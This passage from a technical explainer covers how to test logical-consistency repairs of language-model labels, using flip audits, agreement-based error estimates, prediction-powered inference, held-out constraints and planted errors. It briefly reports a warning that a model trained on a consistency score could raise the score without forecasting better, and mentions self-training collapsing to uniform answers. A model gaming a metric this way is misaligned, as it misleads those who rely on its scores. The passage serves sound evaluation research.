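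Very small datasets behaved differently. When the model trained on the 30 problems from one year's AIME, an American mathematics competition, it settled on one response to nearly every problem, but its accuracy didn't collapse. Shafayat and colleagues suspect that once the answers agreed, the rewards no longer pushed the model to change.

Repairing the model's answers once before training is like using the fixed labels, while repairing its new answers after every round is like using the moving ones. Logical constraints would rule out some forms of collapse, such as answering "true" to everything, but they would often still allow a model to reject every positive statement. Repeated repair could therefore reward a model for learning to do so, much as majority voting rewarded giving the same answer to every problem.

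## How can a repair be tested before training?

A low violation rate after a repair shows only that the solver made the labels largely satisfy the constraints. In the whale example, the repaired labels were fully consistent, but all of them were wrong.

Consistency is a better guide to accuracy before a repair than after it. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* measured how badly different models' forecasts broke ten rules of probability and compared this with the forecasts' accuracy. One rule is that the probability of A, multiplied by the probability of B given A, must equal the probability of A and B together. Models that broke this rule more badly also tended to forecast worse, with a correlation of 0.92 on questions from forecasting websites and 0.71 on questions based on news articles. For the negation rule, which requires the probabilities of A and not-A to add up to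 1, the correlation was 0.60 on the website questions but −0.36 on the news questions. Consistency and accuracy are linked partly because stronger models do better on both.

Adjusting one model's forecasts to make them consistent didn't reliably make them more accurate. The researchers also warn that a model trained on the consistency score could learn to raise that score without forecasting better. A test of a repair therefore needs information that the solver didn't use.

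### Checking a sample of the flips

With true/false labels, every flip either corrects a wrong label or spoils a right one. If the solver flips k of m labels and a share q of those flips are correct, accuracy changes by

gain = k(2q − 1) / m

Suppose a repair flips 500 of 5,000 labels and 70% of the flips are correct, close to ConCoRD's 72%. It then fixes 350 labels and breaks 150, so accuracy rises by 4 percentage points.

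The researcher doesn't know q, but a person can estimate it by judging a random sample of the flips. If 70 of 100 sampled flips are correct, the 95% range for q is

0.7 ± 1.96 × √(0.7 × 0.3 / 100) = 0.61 to 0.79

and the gain is somewhere between about 2 and 6 points. (The range is really a little narrower, because the sample covers a fifth of all the flips.) That is enough to conclude that the repair helped. If q were only 0.55, the person would have to check about 220 of the 500 flips to reach the same conclusion.

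Checking flips is much more efficient than checking labels in general. A random sample of 100 from all 5,000 labels would contain only about ten flips, and the range for the gain would be about −2 to +10 points. The sample of flips should still be random. Checking only the highest-scoring flips could mislead, since Africa and Mani showed that higher-scoring answers are sometimes wrong more often.

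The person should judge each statement without seeing the model's answer or the solver's label, since either could influence the verdict. Recording which rules forced each flip also helps, because one bad rule can cause many wrong flips, and removing it is better than correcting them one at a time.

This audit measures the change in accuracy but not the final accuracy, because it leaves out the 4,500 labels that the solver didn't change, which include the model's consistent errors. Suppose the person also checks 200 of the unchanged labels and finds that 86% are correct. Accuracy after the repair is then 0.1 × 70% + 0.9 × 86%, or about 84%, give or take 4 points.

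The same two percentages help in choosing whether to flip or drop the disputed answers. Dropping all 500 leaves 4,500 labels that are 86% correct, while flipping them gives 5,000 that are 84% correct. Flipping produces the more accurate set only if q is higher than the accuracy of the unchanged labels. Average accuracy isn't enough to decide, though, because Wen and colleagues found that equally accurate label sets can have different effects.

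### Estimating accuracy from agreement

It is sometimes possible to estimate accuracy without any gold labels, by comparing several classifiers. Platanios and colleagues start from the fact that two true/false classifiers agree when both are right or both are wrong. If e₁ and e₂ are their error rates and e₁₂ is the share of statements that both get wrong, they agree on a share

a₁₂ = 1 − e₁ − e₂ + 2e₁₂

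If the errors are independent, e₁₂ equals e₁ × e₂, and the equation becomes

2a₁₂ − 1 = (1 − 2e₁)(1 − 2e₂)

Three classifiers give three equations with three unknown error rates. Suppose A and B agree on 74% of statements, A and C on 66%, and B and C on 62%. Then

(1 − 2e_A)² = 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64

so 1 − 2e_A is 0.8 and A's error rate is 10%. The same calculation gives 20% for B and 30% for C. Error rates of 90%, 80% and 70% would produce exactly the same agreement, so the method has to assume that the classifiers do better than chance.

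To test a repair, A could be the repaired labels, and B and C the labels from two other models that played no part in the repair. Repeating the calculation with the unrepaired labels as A would show whether the repair lowered the error rate. The repaired and unrepaired labels can't both be used in the same calculation, because they are mostly identical.

The calculation fails when classifiers make the same mistakes. Platanios and colleagues tested it on classifiers from NELL, a program that learns facts from web pages. The classifiers sorted phrases into categories such as "city" and "animal" using different evidence, such as spelling or nearby verbs. Even so, pairs of them were wrong together, on average, about nine times as often as they would have been if their errors were independent. Some of the estimated error rates fell outside the possible range. The team then added a fourth classifier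 and looked for the error rates that fit the observed agreement with as little dependence between the classifiers' errors as possible. These estimates were almost six times closer to the true error rates.

In 2017, Platanios and colleagues added logical constraints. Their program estimates the true labels and each classifier's error rate together. If a phrase probably names an animal and a classifier calls it a city, the program counts that as evidence that the classifier is wrong. With six classifiers and seven mutually exclusive categories, its error-rate estimates were off by about 2.5 percentage points per classifier, compared with 4.0 for estimates based on a majority vote. Constraints can also rule out a solution that reverses every label. Most phrases name neither a city nor an animal, so reversing the labels would make most phrases name both, which the constraints forbid.

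Language models are a harder case than NELL's classifiers because they learn from much of the same text. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini in forecasts on 568 questions. The paper puts the usual figure for human forecasters at 0.1 to 0.3. Better models may not solve the problem, because *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models have more strongly correlated errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but their majority vote was only 84.3% accurate, below the 90.5% of the best single model.

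If three models agreed with one another on 95% of statements, the method would give each an estimated error rate of 2.6%. Each could still be wrong on 20% of statements if it made most of its mistakes together with the others. The amount of overlap varies, and Tan and colleagues found little overlap between the self-consistent errors of a Qwen and a Llama model. But measuring overlap requires gold labels, which the method was meant to avoid.

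### Combining a few gold labels with many model judgments

A small number of gold labels can correct for a model's errors without any assumption that those errors are independent. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, estimate an average from a model's predictions and then subtract the model's average error on a small trusted sample. For label repair, the predictions could come from a second model that judges whether each repaired label is correct:

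accuracy = judge's approval rate on unchecked labels − (judge's approval rate on the sample − person's approval rate on the sample)

Suppose the judge approves 90% of 4,800 unchecked labels. A person checks another 200 labels and finds 166 correct (83%), while the judge approves 182 of the same 200 (91%). The judge's approval rate on this sample is 8 points higher than the accuracy the person found, so subtracting 8 points from 90% gives an estimated accuracy of 82% for the unchecked labels.

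Let f be 1 if the judge approves a label and 0 if it doesn't, and let Y be the same for the person. With n checked and N unchecked labels, the 95% range is the estimate plus or minus

1.96 × √(Var(f − Y)/n + Var(f)/N)

If the judge wrongly approved 20 labels in the sample and wrongly rejected 4, the range is 4.7 points either way. The person's 200 labels alone would give a range of 5.2 points either way, so the judge narrows it only slightly. If the judge had wrongly approved only 6 and wrongly rejected 2, the range would shrink to about 2.9 points.

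A poor judge can even make the range wider than the person's labels alone would. *PPI++* (2023) prevents this by using the data to choose how much weight to give the predictions. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives formulas for the number of gold labels a study needs, and warns that treating predictions as gold labels leads to planning too small a sample.

A judge that shares the labeling model's misconceptions does less damage here than in the agreement method. It approves many wrong labels, but the person finds such errors in their sample, and the correction grows. This widens the estimate's range but doesn't make the estimate false.

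The method fails if the checked labels aren't representative. If the person checks only easy statements, where the judge's estimate is just 2 points too high, the corrected estimate becomes 88% instead of 82%. Angelopoulos and colleagues can adjust for some kinds of difference between the sample and the rest, but not all. The judge must also be independent of the checked labels, so a researcher who used those labels to improve the judge's prompt needs new ones. Labels used to tune the solver's weights are unsuitable too, because the repair already fits them. Kassner and colleagues kept their tuning labels separate from the test data.

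*Noisy but Valid* (2026) instead uses the trusted sample to estimate how often the judge approves correct labels and how often it approves wrong ones. In the example, it approves 162 of 166 correct labels (98%) and 20 of 34 wrong ones (59%). An overall approval rate of 90% then implies an accuracy of (0.90 − 0.59) / (0.98 − 0.59), or about 80%. This assumes that both rates also hold for the unchecked labels. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) allows separate rates for different parts of a dataset, since judges can be better on some parts than on others. Flipped and unchanged labels are an obvious place to use separate rates, because the flips are the cases where the evidence conflicts.

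### Held-out constraints, planted errors and outside evidence

Another check is to hide some constraints from the solver and count how many of them the labels violate before and after the repair. Suppose the solver repairs the whale answers without the rule that anything that produces milk is a mammal. It changes "a whale is a mammal" to false but leaves "a whale produces milk" as true, which violates the hidden rule. This new violation suggests that the solver changed the wrong answer.

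The hidden rules mustn't follow from the ones the solver used. If the solver already enforces "a tree is a plant" and "a plant is not a vertebrate", its labels will automatically satisfy "a tree is not a vertebrate". Hiding whole types of rule is a stricter test, and the adjusted forecasts in the forecasting study didn't reliably pass it. Testing on hidden rules can detect a repair that fits only the rules the solver used, but it won't detect labels that are consistent but false, such as a flat-earther's, because they also satisfy the hidden rules.

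A researcher can test how well the solver handles known errors by reversing some answers that a person has confirmed as correct, running the repair, and counting how many of them the solver restores and how many other correct answers it overturns. The result depends on which errors the researcher plants. A single wrong answer among correct ones is easy to find because related answers contradict it. A group of false answers that support one another, such as that a whale is a fish, has gills and is not a mammal, better imitates a consistent error.

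Planted errors also need realistic confidences. If they all have a confidence of 0.6 but the model's real mistakes have 0.9, the solver will correct the planted ones too easily. Even a careful test may be too optimistic. For example, the advantage of QXR, the method that deletes conflicting claims, was less reliable on retrieved documents than on planted contradictions.

Evidence from outside the model can reveal errors that are consistent with the model's other answers, because it doesn't depend on those answers. For the forecasting study, the researchers wrote questions from news articles and used a language model with internet access to look up what had happened. In their tests, fewer than 5% of the resulting labels were wrong.

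Small random mistakes in such evidence matter little. If a checker is wrong 5% of the time regardless of whether a flip is correct, a true q of 0.70 appears as 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.68. The estimated gain in the earlier example falls from 4 points to 3.6. Mistakes that match the model's own are more serious. If a common misconception appears both in the model's training data and on the pages the checker finds, the checker will approve flips that spread it.

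### Feeding corrections back into the repair

A person's judgments can improve the repair as well as test it. In a small trial with *BeliefBank*, Kassner and colleagues had a person correct every wrong belief in the memory, six on average, after the first tenth of the questions. The solver then continued as usual. The final F1 and consistency each rose by 2 percentage points, on top of the gain from the corrected beliefs themselves. The corrections seem to have helped the solver resolve later conflicts correctly.

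Kassner and colleagues call this result preliminary. They also don't specify whether the person corrected six beliefs in total per run or six per animal or plant. Six for each of the 85 animals and plants would mean about 510 corrections, which is much more work for the same gain.

A solver can treat corrected labels as hard clauses, so that no later repair overturns them. Those labels then no longer provide an independent test, so the researcher has to check a fresh sample of flips.

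### When no person can judge the flips

Some statements can't yet be checked against a known answer. The forecasting study includes 3,000 sets of linked questions about events up to 2028. If a repair changes a model's answer to one of them, nobody can check whether the new answer is right until the outcome is known. The researchers propose consistency as a substitute measure of forecasting skill, but the correlations that support this come from unrepaired forecasts.

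The answers that a repair flips on questions about 2028 can't be checked yet. A researcher could audit flipped answers on questions that resolve within a few weeks and assume that the same share is correct for 2028. Prediction-powered inference similarly assumes that the checked cases resemble the rest, but distant events may well produce different errors. Agreement with other models is also weak evidence, because models' forecasting errors are strongly correlated.

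A repair can still be tested on held-out constraints and on errors planted among questions with known answers. Both tests can show that a repair is bad, but neither can establish that more than half of its flips are correct. Without that assurance, dropping the disputed answers is safer than flipping them.
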